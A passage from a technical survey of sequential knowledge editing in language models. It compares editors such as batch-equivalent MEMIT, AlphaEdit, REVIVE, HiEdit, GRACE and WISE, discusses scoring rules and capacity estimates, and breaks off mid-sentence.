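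Here $C_k$ and $C_r$ are upper limits on the lengths of the keys and the required shifts, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^T$; $\alpha$ is a lower limit on how strongly the keys, on average, use any direction.

A layer with a single weight shows where the three growth rates come from. Suppose the layer holds one old key, equal to 1, and every new edit also has the key 1 and needs a shift of 1. An editor that ignores past edits adds 1/2 to the weight at every step. One that also protects the keys of past edits adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. The batch-equivalent total after $t$ edits is $t/(t+1)$.

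| Edits | Past ignored | Past keys protected | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 0.9999 |

No fact needed a shift of more than 1, so the first two editors overshoot badly. But this is a worst case, which assumes that every edit adds its full shift in the same direction, however far the weight has already moved. An editor that measured the shift on the current weights would add less each time. The bounds therefore give the maximum rate at which the weights could grow, and finding the actual rate requires experiments.

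The three types of editor ranked in the same order in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Editors that did not account for past edits damaged the model within a few hundred edits, while those that protected past keys lasted for thousands. For the version of MEMIT with protected keys, the norm shot up at around 6,000 edits, and edit success and sentiment accuracy fell sharply at the same point. Such rapid growth doesn't contradict the logarithmic bound, because $C_k$ and $C_r$ can grow once the weights do, but it means the bound is of little use for predicting a collapse.

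The proof of the constant bound requires the edited keys to span the key space, which has 14,336 dimensions in Llama 3 8B. Ten thousand keys cannot span it, so strictly the bound applies only to longer sequences of edits than any in these experiments. In practice, the norms under batch-equivalent editing kept rising, though slowly. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, the norm of the lowest edited layer rose from 170 to 212, and the norms of the other four layers rose by between 4% and 12%. The increase in the lowest layer slowed from 7 over the first thousand of these edits to 3 over the last thousand.

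### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

Liu and colleagues tested the batch-equivalent form of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B with one fact per update. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was the model's most probable one. The last row gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
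|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Generalization | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Locality | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| MMLU | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

Reliability and general knowledge hold up well over the sequence. Generalization on CounterFact is weak, but it was already weak after 1,000 edits, so most of the problem comes from how the editor writes a fact, not from accumulation.

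The very low locality figures seem to measure agreement with the dataset's answers rather than with the model's answers before editing. In the same paper, GRACE scored only 21.6% on CounterFact, even though it leaves the original weights of Llama 3 8B unchanged. Wang and colleagues report 21.7% for the unedited model under a similar scoring rule.

Against that baseline, batch-equivalent editing did little measurable harm to Llama 3, which scored 20.8% after 10,000 edits with a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit. The tables include no score for the unedited Qwen3-8B, so the damage from its first 1,000 edits is unknown. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, its score fell from 11.3% to 8.8%, so it lost more than a fifth of the dataset answers it was still giving, though it lost almost none on ZsRE.

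The results also depend on how the update is implemented. The rule is mathematically exact, but rounding errors build up over successive steps. Liu and colleagues compared three implementations after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B. The fastest, which updates both the inverse of $A$ and the weights from their previous values, had a reliability of 81.2%. Recomputing the inverse at every step raised this to 88.2%. Only the version that also recomputed the weights from the original ones matched the batch result of 91.3%. That version keeps running sums over all past edits and solves the batch problem again at each step, rather than updating the previous weights.

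The reported speed is for the quickest version, which wrote 10,000 facts into Llama 3 8B in about 9 hours on one GPU, compared with 15 to 28 hours for five other editors. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of edits, which would matter for a store of events that keeps growing.

The proof of equivalence also assumes that the keys and the required shifts stay fixed, so the editor has to keep a copy of the original model and compute them there. This works for one layer, or for several layers that the editor treats independently. In MEMIT's multi-layer procedure, a change to layer 4 alters the keys that reach layer 5, so equivalence is no longer guaranteed. Liu and colleagues applied their update to that procedure anyway, and it performed about as well as a true batch or better. With targets from the original model, reliability on CounterFact was 89.7%, against 92.1% for the batch. With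 targets from the current, edited model, it was 93.8% on CounterFact and 98.3% on ZsRE, where the batch scored 91.3%.

Matching the result of a batch edit removes the penalty for writing facts one at a time, but not conflicts between the facts. If two edits have the same key and different target values, a least-squares solution falls between the targets, whatever order the edits came in. CounterFact hardly tests this because its edits seldom share a subject. Ruth Calder's events would all share a subject, and Liu and colleagues list such edits as an open problem that can lead to interference and overwriting.

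### Other ways to keep a model stable

Some researchers have looked at which parts of a weight matrix the accumulated changes damage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^T$$

Each term takes the part of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The terms with the largest singular values dominate.

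Researchers rebuilt feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B from only the leading terms that make up 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model recovered about 63% of its original performance on four language tasks. Some of that may come from guessing, because these tasks have only a few possible answers. In a more convincing test, they added random changes of equal size to different groups of terms. Changes to the dominant terms hurt performance badly, while changes to the weakest ones hardly affected it.

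MEMIT then made 2,000 CounterFact edits to the model in 20 rounds of 100. The model was stable for about ten rounds and had collapsed by the twentieth, by which point its dominant directions were almost at right angles to the original ones. The rotation and the collapse happened together, and the experiment with random changes suggests that the rotation causes the collapse.

Their remedy, REVIVE, filters each weight change before the editor applies it. With the leading $k$ vectors as the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$, the filtered change is

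$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = \left(I - U_kU_k^T\right)\Delta W\left(I - V_kV_k^T\right)$$

REVIVE removes every part of the weight change that reads from a dominant input direction or writes to a dominant output direction of the matrix. AlphaEdit's projection is similar, but it protects the keys in a sample of text rather than the matrix's strongest directions. With REVIVE, MEMIT reached 83.5% reliability on ZsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, made in 100 rounds of 100. Zhang and colleagues also tested up to 20,000 edits.

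The analysis by Liu and colleagues is a reason for caution, because a filter that never enlarges an update leaves the growth rate in their bounds unchanged. The updates still add up. They tried four such filters, RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and SPHERE, on a version of AlphaEdit without protection for past edits, and each postponed collapse by only a few hundred edits. They didn't test REVIVE, which is also a filter of this kind. Growth outside the dominant directions may do less harm, which would explain REVIVE's better results. Grouping the edits may also have helped, since the weights changed only 100 times.

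Another group of editors relies on normalization. For each edit, the editor takes the vector that enters the weight matrix and the gradient at the matrix's output, and joins them into one vector $z$. It then rescales each component, using the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that component over all edits so far:

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}$$

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this rescaling "lifelong normalization" in *More Edits, More Stable* and find it in several editors that keep working through long sequences of edits. UltraEdit puts the rescaled vectors directly into a ridge regression formula, while RLEdit and MALMEN first pass them through a trained network.

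Ma and colleagues removed the normalization from all three editors on Llama 3 8B, and performance collapsed. They tested UltraEdit and RLEdit with 20,000 edits, written in 200 steps of 100. Edits in the second half of a sequence succeeded more often when the editor had already written the first half than when it skipped the first half, although one would expect earlier edits to interfere with later ones.

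Their explanation is that early edits give the editor a better estimate of what a typical gradient looks like, as a larger sample would. Better estimates keep the updates small and nearly at right angles to each other, so they interfere less. Small updates also keep the gradients from drifting, which keeps the estimates accurate. Their editor, StableEdit, starts with a warm-up on similar edits and corrects for both the scale of the components and the correlations between them.

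The theory assumes that all edits come from one fixed distribution and that the gradients drift less and less. These assumptions are reasonable for shuffled ZsRE questions but less so for a record of events, where later entries may differ systematically from earlier ones because a person has changed jobs or moved to another country.

Wang and colleagues change fewer layers per edit. Their method, HiEdit, extends RLEdit with a second trained network that uses the gradients for a fact to pick the layers to change, about half of those available. This network's reward is the difference between the result with the chosen layers and the result with all of them. After 8,000 single ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, HiEdit's reliability was 82.1%, against 81.4% for RLEdit. On the earliest edits in the sequence, the average of reliability and generalization was 75.2% for HiEdit and 70.7% for RLEdit. The advantage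 was larger on Gemma 2 9B, where reliability was 82.1% against 69.1%.

Wang and colleagues also let RLEdit change randomly chosen layers. Reliability was still 81.0%, but locality fell to 30.3%, compared with 48.4% for HiEdit. The choice of layers had little effect on whether an edit worked but a large effect on the model's other answers. Hase and colleagues had also found little effect on whether an edit worked, for single edits. In runs of up to 20,000 edits, models edited with other methods scored sharply lower on general language tasks after about 5,000 edits. They report that the model edited with HiEdit stayed close to the unedited model on most of these tasks at 10,000 edits and still performed well at 20,000.

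Results for the same editor can differ greatly between papers. Li and colleagues reported that RLEdit still worked after more than 20,000 edits, and Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 81.4% after 8,000 single edits. Liu and colleagues, making single ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, measured 93.8% after 300 edits and zero after 6,000. RLEdit learns from sample sequences, so differences in its training could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a success rate from one paper is weak evidence that an editor will keep working in another setting.

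### How the scoring rule changes the result

Wang and colleagues scored Llama 3 8B after the same kind of run, with 8,000 single CounterFact edits, under two rules. CounterFact's original rule only compares the probabilities of the new and old answers, while a stricter rule requires the tokens of the new answer to be the model's top choices. The figures are percentages.

| Editor | New answer more probable than old | New answer is the top choice |
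|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.2 | 0.3 |
| ROME | 59.3 | 1.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.1 | 11.6 |
| RLEdit | 66.4 | 27.9 |
| HiEdit | 66.5 | 31.7 |

Under the original rule, AlphaEdit scores highest and even plain fine-tuning scores fairly well. Under the stricter rule, fine-tuning and ROME fail completely, and HiEdit scores nearly three times as high as AlphaEdit. A model ruined by editing produces more or less arbitrary probabilities, so it passes the original rule's comparison of two probabilities about half the time by chance. A score of 50% to 60% under that rule after a long sequence of edits may therefore mean that the model no longer works at all.

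ZsRE has a different problem. Its standard score is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first, usually under teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues showed that teacher forcing inflates success rates, and it also raises the score a model gets before any editing. Wang and colleagues report that the unedited Llama 3 8B scores 36.6% on ZsRE facts that have yet to be added. When Ren and colleagues let the unedited Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer ZsRE questions freely, it got 2.7% right. The models and question sets differ somewhat, but a gap that large suggests that a model can get about a third of the full score without editing.

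Locality scores on ZsRE can even rise after editing. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the unedited Llama 3 8B scored 38.6%, and the same model scored 48.4% after 8,000 HiEdit edits. The higher score cannot mean that the edited model is closer to the original, because the unedited model is the original. The edited model had probably learned to answer in the style of the dataset, which raised its score.

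### Free answers and a retrieval baseline

Ren and colleagues ran sequential edits under conditions closer to real use. The edited model wrote up to 50 tokens without help, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. People checked 250 of these judgements and agreed with 96% of them.

The comparison included a retrieval method, SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), which filters its search results before placing them in the prompt. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after the full ZsRE sequence:

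| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

The full sequence is short compared with those in the other papers. Many of the reliability scores are multiples of about 0.077 percentage points, which implies roughly 1,300 facts. Even so, ROME and MEMIT both failed before the end. ROME's reliability was 73% after 10 edits, 43% after 20 and 2% after 50. MEMIT's was still 71% after 500 edits but fell to zero by 1,000, a sudden collapse like those described in earlier work.

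AlphaEdit's accuracy on the edited facts declined slowly. It was 83% when the method wrote a single fact, 84% after 200 edits, 74% after 1,000 and 69% at the end of the sequence. More than half of the final 31-point shortfall from 100% was therefore present from the first edit.

AlphaEdit and SCR differ most in portability. With AlphaEdit, the model scored 8.6%, which means it could state a new fact but could seldom use it. With the fact in its prompt, the same model scored 46.4%. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that editors often change what a model outputs without giving it knowledge it can reason with.

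AlphaEdit's result also depends on the model and the settings. Its reliability after the sequence of edits was almost zero on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and 28.1% on the larger Llama 2 13B, where SCR reached 68.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, changing the strength of the ridge term from 10 to 1 lowered AlphaEdit's reliability from 66.7% to 37.2%. A second dataset, which changes facts about subjects that have popular Wikipedia pages, was also harder for AlphaEdit. Its reliability there was 30.5%, and locality fell to 1.3% from the unedited model's 30.2%. SCR had 88.2% reliability and 28.4% locality. AlphaEdit also did poorly on events, which Ren and colleagues tested.

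They also checked locality by comparing each answer with the unedited model's answer, token by token, so even a harmless change of wording counted as a failure. After sequential editing with AlphaEdit, only 1.3% of answers to unrelated questions were identical, down from 20.7% after a single edit. SCR, which uses retrieval to change the prompt and leaves the model intact, kept 46.0% of answers identical, so retrieval also changes unrelated answers.

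SCR takes in a new fact much faster than an editor does, but answers more slowly. Its performance sets the level an editor would have to reach before anyone had a practical reason to prefer the editor, though it does not show what a model's weights can hold.

The batch-equivalent editors of Liu and colleagues have the best results over long sequences of single edits, but their scores measure the probability of the right answer rather than what the model generates freely. Ren and colleagues used free generation but did not test those editors. The table lists the main results, all of which concern short facts, and their test conditions.

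| Source | Method | Model | Data | Edits (per update) | What counts as correct | Reliability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | MEMIT, batch-equivalent | Qwen3-8B | CounterFact | 10,000 (1) | New answer is the top choice | 91.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | MEMIT, batch-equivalent | Qwen3-8B | ZsRE | 10,000 (1) | New answer is the top choice | 90.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | AlphaEdit, batch-equivalent | Llama 3 8B | CounterFact | 10,000 (1) | New answer is the top choice | 92.5 |
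| Zhang and colleagues | MEMIT with REVIVE | Llama 3 8B | ZsRE | 10,000 (100) | Customary ZsRE score | 83.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | HiEdit | Llama 3 8B | ZsRE | 8,000 (1) | Share of answer tokens ranked first | 82.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | HiEdit | Llama 3 8B | CounterFact | 8,000 (1) | New answer more probable than old | 66.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | HiEdit | Llama 3 8B | CounterFact | 8,000 (1) | New answer is the top choice | 31.7 |
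| Ren and colleagues | AlphaEdit | Llama 3.1 8B | ZsRE | About 1,300 (1) | Free answer with the right meaning | 69.5 |
| Ren and colleagues | SCR (retrieval) | Llama 3.1 8B | ZsRE | About 1,300 (no weight updates) | Free answer with the right meaning | 84.4 |

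## How much the edited weights can hold

Several editors have written 20,000 or more short facts into a model. Three limits determine how many more they could write. The weights can hold only a limited number of bits, one weight matrix can map only a limited number of keys to freely chosen values, and new writes can interfere with old ones well before either limit is reached. Most editing runs use a tiny part of the available bits, and editors usually fail before they run out of keys, so interference matters most in practice.

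### Bits per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, choosing details such as birth date, birth city, university and employer at random. A model can't guess such facts, so whatever it reliably gets right must come from its weights. A birth city drawn from 200 options carries $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. If the trained model gives the right city a probability of $p$, it has learned

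$$\log_2 200 - \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits, which is 7.6 when the model is certain and 6.6 when $p$ is one half. Without the name, each biography carries about 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up what a model had learned about everyone, including the names, and divided by its number of weights.

The models were versions of GPT-2 with between 1 million and 500 million weights, trained from scratch. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored about 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. Changing a model's depth or width, or even removing all its feed-forward layers, made little difference to this capacity. Attention layers can therefore store facts too, although locate-then-edit methods don't edit them.

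The number of exposures matters much more. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven times as much useless text, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures. At 1,000 exposures, the useless text reduced the amount stored by a factor of only 1.3. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about 1 trillion weights and 100 passes over the data. These results concern ordinary training, not editing, but they are a reason for caution about events, which may appear in only one report.

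Other estimates of the constant vary. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight on data with no general patterns to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to another family of small transformers and found only 0.78 bits per weight. Both figures include all memorized data, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, so the three numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

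### A ceiling of about four million events

These rates give a rough upper limit for events. Suppose an event has one of 3,650 dates (ten years), one of 1,000 places, two participants out of 10,000 people, and 100 bits of content. It then carries

$$\log_2 3650 + \log_2 1000 + \log_2\binom{10000}{2} + 100 \approx 11.8 + 10.0 + 25.6 + 100 \approx 147 \text{ bits}$$

Recording who sold the boat and who bought it, if that matters, adds one bit. The 100 bits of content are an assumption, equal to about ten independent choices among a thousand options each.

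Editors of Llama 3 8B often change five feed-forward matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. Together these have about 294 million weights, which at 2 bits each could hold 587 million bits, or roughly 4 million events. The other estimates give different totals:

| Source of the estimate | Bits per weight | Events in five matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 7.2 million |
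| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 4.0 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 2.0 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 1.6 million |

These totals are upper limits, because the calculation treats the five matrices as empty when in a trained model they already hold knowledge from pretraining. The rates also come from training all of a model's weights together, with many exposures to each fact. An editor changes less than 4% of the weights in Llama 3 8B and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, even though the rest has to use the new information.

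The calculation also counts each event once, as if a single stored record could be recalled from any cue. An edit works in only one direction, so making the sale reachable from both the person and the place may take more room. The calculation leaves out the names themselves, which a model would have to learn if the people were new to it.

The ceiling is still useful because most editing runs stay far below it. Ten thousand events would need about 1.5 million of the 587 million bits, so even if pretraining had filled the matrices completely, the events would have to displace only about 0.25% of their contents. If editing ruins a model after a few thousand short facts, a shortage of bits is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

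### How many keys one matrix can separate

A matrix with plenty of unused bits can still run out of separate keys. Suppose an editor wants a matrix with $m$ columns to map the keys $k_1, \ldots, k_n$ to freely chosen values exactly. Each row $w$ of the matrix then has to satisfy one equation per key,

$$w \cdot k_i = v_i, \qquad i = 1, \ldots, n$$

where $v_i$ is that row's component of the value for key $i$. The row has $m$ adjustable numbers. It can satisfy $m$ equations with any right-hand sides, provided that the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. But there are never more than $m$ independent vectors with $m$ components. Once the editor has $m$ independent keys, any further key is a weighted sum of them, and its value follows from theirs:

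$$k_{m+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i k_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wk_{m+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,Wk_i$$

This is why, in the earlier two-dimensional example, giving the key $(1,1)$ a new value had to change the value of at least one of the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

For Llama 3 8B, the limit is $m = 14{,}336$ keys per matrix, and keeping old values exactly uses up part of it. If the old keys include $q$ linearly independent ones, the weight change must produce zero for all of them, which leaves room for $m - q$ new keys. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) measured this kind of room in knowledge-graph embeddings, which are simpler models that represent facts with vectors. With 256 dimensions, 15 of the 16 relations with at least 1,000 protected facts left no direction free for an edit.

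AlphaEdit protects the keys of 100,000 triples, about seven times the number of dimensions in Llama 3 8B's matrices, so strict protection might leave no room for edits. It therefore ignores directions that the old keys use only weakly. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that on Llama 3 8B only a few dozen directions exceed AlphaEdit's cutoff. This leaves almost the whole space open to edits, and switching off AlphaEdit's projection hardly changed the results. Most of the protection came from the ridge term, which keeps the weight changes small. Lowering the cutoff to protect more directions improved the model's answers about similar subjects but sharply reduced success on the edits and their rewordings.

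AlphaEdit only loosely protects the keys it is meant to preserve. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that the edits change the outputs for these keys, that the error grows as edits accumulate, and that it is often larger than with MEMIT.

Published edit counts suggest that editors usually fail for reasons other than running out of room for new keys. AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B, which could have used at most 2,000 of more than 14,000 open directions. Liu and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into the same model in one batch, and the model still worked. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's performance declined after about 5,000 edits in a run of 10,000, and they suggest that its null space may have filled up. But 5,000 keys would fill only about a third of that space in a model with matrices as large as those of Llama 3 8B.

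Runs of 20,000 edits exceed the limit for a single matrix of this size, but editing methods generally change several matrices, whose effects add up. Five matrices could in principle fit 71,680 keys, ignoring that a change in one layer alters the keys in the next. These methods also don't have to reproduce every value exactly.

Linear independence is only a minimum requirement, because independent keys can still be very similar. Suppose an edit to one row of the matrix should raise its output for the key $(1, 0.01)$ by 1 and leave its output for $(1, 0)$ unchanged. The row then has to change by $(0, 100)$, which shifts its output for the key $(0, 1)$ by 100. Events that share people, places and dates may well have similar keys, so writing them into the weights could cause large unintended shifts like this one long before the number of keys reaches the number of dimensions.

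### Recall without exact values

A model answers correctly as long as the right token scores highest, even if the value vector is somewhat off. This weaker requirement allows many more memories. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, studied a $d \times d$ matrix $W$ that has to link $n$ random keys to $n$ random targets. The score of target $u_j$ for key $k_i$ is $u_j^TWk_i$, and recall succeeds if every key gives its own target the highest score. They proved that for large $d$ this is possible up to

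$$n \ln n = \frac{d^2}{2}$$

and impossible beyond it.

A rough calculation gives the same limit. If the right targets score about 1, the scores of wrong targets vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$. The highest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above zero. Recall starts to fail when this highest wrong score reaches 1, which happens at $2n\ln n = d^2$.

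For $d = 4{,}096$, the formula allows about 630,000 pairs, more than 150 times the number of dimensions. Picking one target out of $n$ takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so at the limit the matrix stores $1/(2\ln 2) \approx 0.72$ bits per weight. This is just over a third of what Allen-Zhu and Li measured for whole transformers.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the same limit with methods from statistical physics. They found that the best matrix raises each correct score just above the highest wrong one. Editing formulas instead fit the whole value vector, which uses capacity for precision the answer may not need.

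Giorlandino and colleagues also calculated the capacity of low-rank matrices, the kind that LoRA adapters use. A matrix with a quarter of the full rank could hold about 62% as many pairs as a full-rank one, and a matrix with half the rank about 92%. They proved these limits for a simplified problem in which each key has its own set of competing targets. For the original problem, they proved that a matrix can hold this many pairs, but not that this is the maximum.

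Events fit this theory poorly because it assumes random keys, each with a different target, and events often share a target, such as a date or a place. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) notes that the capacity of a linear memory may be as low as $d$ when keys can share targets.

### Load and interference

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a measure of how full a memory is, called the load ratio:

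$$\rho = \frac{I}{\kappa M}$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits the memory has to retain, $M$ is the number of weights available, and $\kappa$ is the number of bits one weight can store. The paper takes $\kappa = 2$ from Allen-Zhu and Li. At a ratio of 1, the memory would be exactly full.

The paper's hypothesis is that the error, beyond the minimum that no amount of memory can remove, is roughly

$$\max_j\left(a_jx_j^{-\alpha_j}\right) + F(\rho)$$

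Each $x_j$ is the amount of one resource: experience to learn from, memory capacity, or computation for writing. The constants $a_j$ and $\alpha_j$ describe how much a shortage of that resource hurts, and the worst shortage sets the size of the first term. The function $F$ represents interference, which stays near zero until the load reaches a critical value $\rho^*$. Beyond that load, new writes start to overwrite old ones. The critical load depends on where the model stores its memories and how it writes them.

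This hypothesis leads to three predictions. If the amount to remember is fixed, extra capacity should first remove the interference and then bring steadily smaller gains. If capacity is fixed, errors should rise once the load passes its critical value. Plots of error against $\rho$ for memories of different sizes should roughly coincide. The paper illustrates these predictions with synthetic curves that assume a critical load of 3 for editing the original weights and 300 for a separate memory module. Neither value was measured, and the prediction that curves for different memory sizes coincide is untested.

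The paper collects its measured evidence from other studies. In one, a system called GradMem stored key-value pairs in a memory of eight vectors. With one update step per write, exact recall fell from 100% for 4 pairs to 32.6% for 96 pairs. With five steps, it was 88.4% for 96 pairs, so more computation during writing let the same memory hold more. The edit counts are also consistent with the idea that the critical load depends on the method, since MEMIT can write far more facts in one batch than one after another.

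Applying the formula to Llama 3 8B shows how low the critical load can be. If each short fact carries as many bits as the event above, which is a generous assumption, AlphaEdit failed at a load of about 0.0005 (2,000 single edits to five matrices), while batch editing still worked at 0.0025 (10,000 facts). The critical loads of the two methods therefore differ by at least a factor of about five, and by this measure the weights were almost empty in both cases. The hypothesis allows for such differences but doesn't predict them, so researchers would have to measure the critical load separately for each editor. The load also leaves out what pretraining had already stored in the same weights.

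### What a LoRA adapter can memorize

A LoRA adapter allows a cleaner measurement, because it starts out empty and the original weights stay fixed. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce text word for word. In one test the text was a long passage in which they replaced anywhere from none to all of the tokens with random ones. The other test was a phone book, with a name in each question and a number as the answer. Across many adapter ranks $r$ and text lengths $\ell$, training reduced the loss by

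$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = C\,r^{\alpha}\,\ell^{-\beta} + b$$

The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of the answer, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. Xu and colleagues fitted the constants to each model and type of text. The reduction in loss grows with rank and shrinks with text length. The formula explained over 98% of the variation in every setting, excluding cases where the final loss was 0.69 or lower. This regularity was measured, unlike the load ratio's critical value. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, the reduction would depend only on $r/\ell$, as in the load-ratio hypothesis.

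A low average loss does not guarantee exact recall. Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token, so it always picks a correct token with a probability above 0.5, which corresponds to a loss below $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If the probability is lower, another token may be more probable. For example, if a 100-token passage has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.2, the average loss is only 0.026, but the model may still get that one token wrong and then have to continue from the wrong text.

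Xu and colleagues found such stubborn tokens in their experiments. Some stayed below the threshold however high the rank was, and 28% of all first errors occurred at a single position. The position of the earliest stubborn token had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first error.

The paper's training method, MemFT, concentrates on these tokens. The threshold version trains only on tokens whose probability is still below 0.5. The sliding version favours tokens near or below the threshold, focuses on the text around the first error, and adds training data gradually. The table compares both versions with ordinary fine-tuning at equal rank. It gives the percentage of correct tokens for random text and the percentage of completely correct numbers for the phone book, averaged over several lengths.

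| Test | Model | Rank | Ordinary fine-tuning | MemFT, threshold | MemFT, sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Qwen3-8B | 128 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 94.4 |
| Random text | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 81.1 |
| Phone book | Qwen3-8B | 32 | 99.5 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Phone book | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 47.0 | 73.9 | 96.1 |

An adapter for Qwen3-8B recalled 40% of the random text after ordinary training and all of it after MemFT, with the same number of trainable weights. Poor recall can therefore result from the training method rather than a lack of capacity. But the sliding version of MemFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on random text with Llama, and the three methods hardly differed on the phone book with Qwen.

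The phone book is the closer match to a store of events because it has thousands of separate entries. The sliding version of MemFT trained on it for 300 to 800 epochs, which is far from writing each event once. The test also used only the exact name to prompt for each number. Like a phone number, a date or surname in an event can't be worked out from the context, and one wrong token can put the sale in Oban on the wrong day.

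## Keeping new memories in separate parameters

A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but its correction applies to every input. An adapter that stores the boat sale in Oban can therefore also change the model's answers about Paris. Other designs use the new memory only for inputs that seem related to it. This protects the rest of the model as long as the design recognizes those inputs, but most of these designs have difficulty doing so.

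### Memories stored as vectors

GRACE, the editor from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), keeps its edits in a list called a codebook, outside the model's weights. Each entry has a key, a radius and a value. The key is the vector at a chosen layer for the last token of the edited question, and the value is a vector that replaces the layer's output. When a question comes in, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the question's vector lies within that key's radius, the layer outputs the stored value. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

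Writing an edit starts with the same search. If no key is near, GRACE adds an entry with a standard starting radius and finds the value by gradient descent. If a nearby key already leads to the right answer, GRACE widens that key's radius to include the new question. If the nearby key leads to a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and shrinks both radii to half the distance between the keys. With a starting radius of 1 and two conflicting keys 1.2 apart, each ends up with a radius of 0.6. Questions about events that share people and places probably have similar vectors, so each new event could shrink the radii of older ones, which would then cover fewer rewordings.

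With a larger starting radius, each codebook entry covers more questions and the codebook stays shorter. With a starting radius of 0.1, the codebook grew to 547 entries, and only 60% of held-out questions fell within any entry's radius. Those that did generally got the right answer, so the failures came from matching questions to entries rather than from the entries' contents.

*NeuralDB* (2025) also stores a key and a value for each fact, and a gate adds the stored value only when the input matches a key. Its experiments went up to 100,000 facts, more than most other editors have written. It builds on locate-then-edit methods, so Ruth Calder's events would probably still share one key and interfere with each other.

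*Larimar* (2024) is one of the few papers to describe its design as episodic memory. An encoder turns text into vectors, and a least-squares formula writes them into a memory matrix in one step, without gradient training. The language model then reads from this matrix as it generates text. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* classes Larimar as memory in parameters. Larimar's editing experiments used the customary short facts, so they don't show that it can store events with times and places, even though its title includes the word "episodic".

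### WISE: a copied layer and a router

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, put new memories in parameters. They copy the second feed-forward matrix $W$ of one layer in the later part of the model, such as layer 27, and train only the copy, $W'$. This copy is the side memory. For each input, a router chooses between the two matrices by measuring how much their outputs differ:

$$\Delta(x) = \left\|(W' - W)\,k(x)\right\|$$

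Here $k(x)$ is the vector that enters the matrix. WISE uses the smallest $\Delta$ among all edits so far as a threshold. Inputs with a larger $\Delta$ go through the side memory, and all others go through the original matrix.

For this to work, edits have to score high and unrelated inputs low. The training loss therefore adds a penalty to the usual loss on the new answer. For an edit $x_e$ and an unrelated input $x_i$, the penalty is

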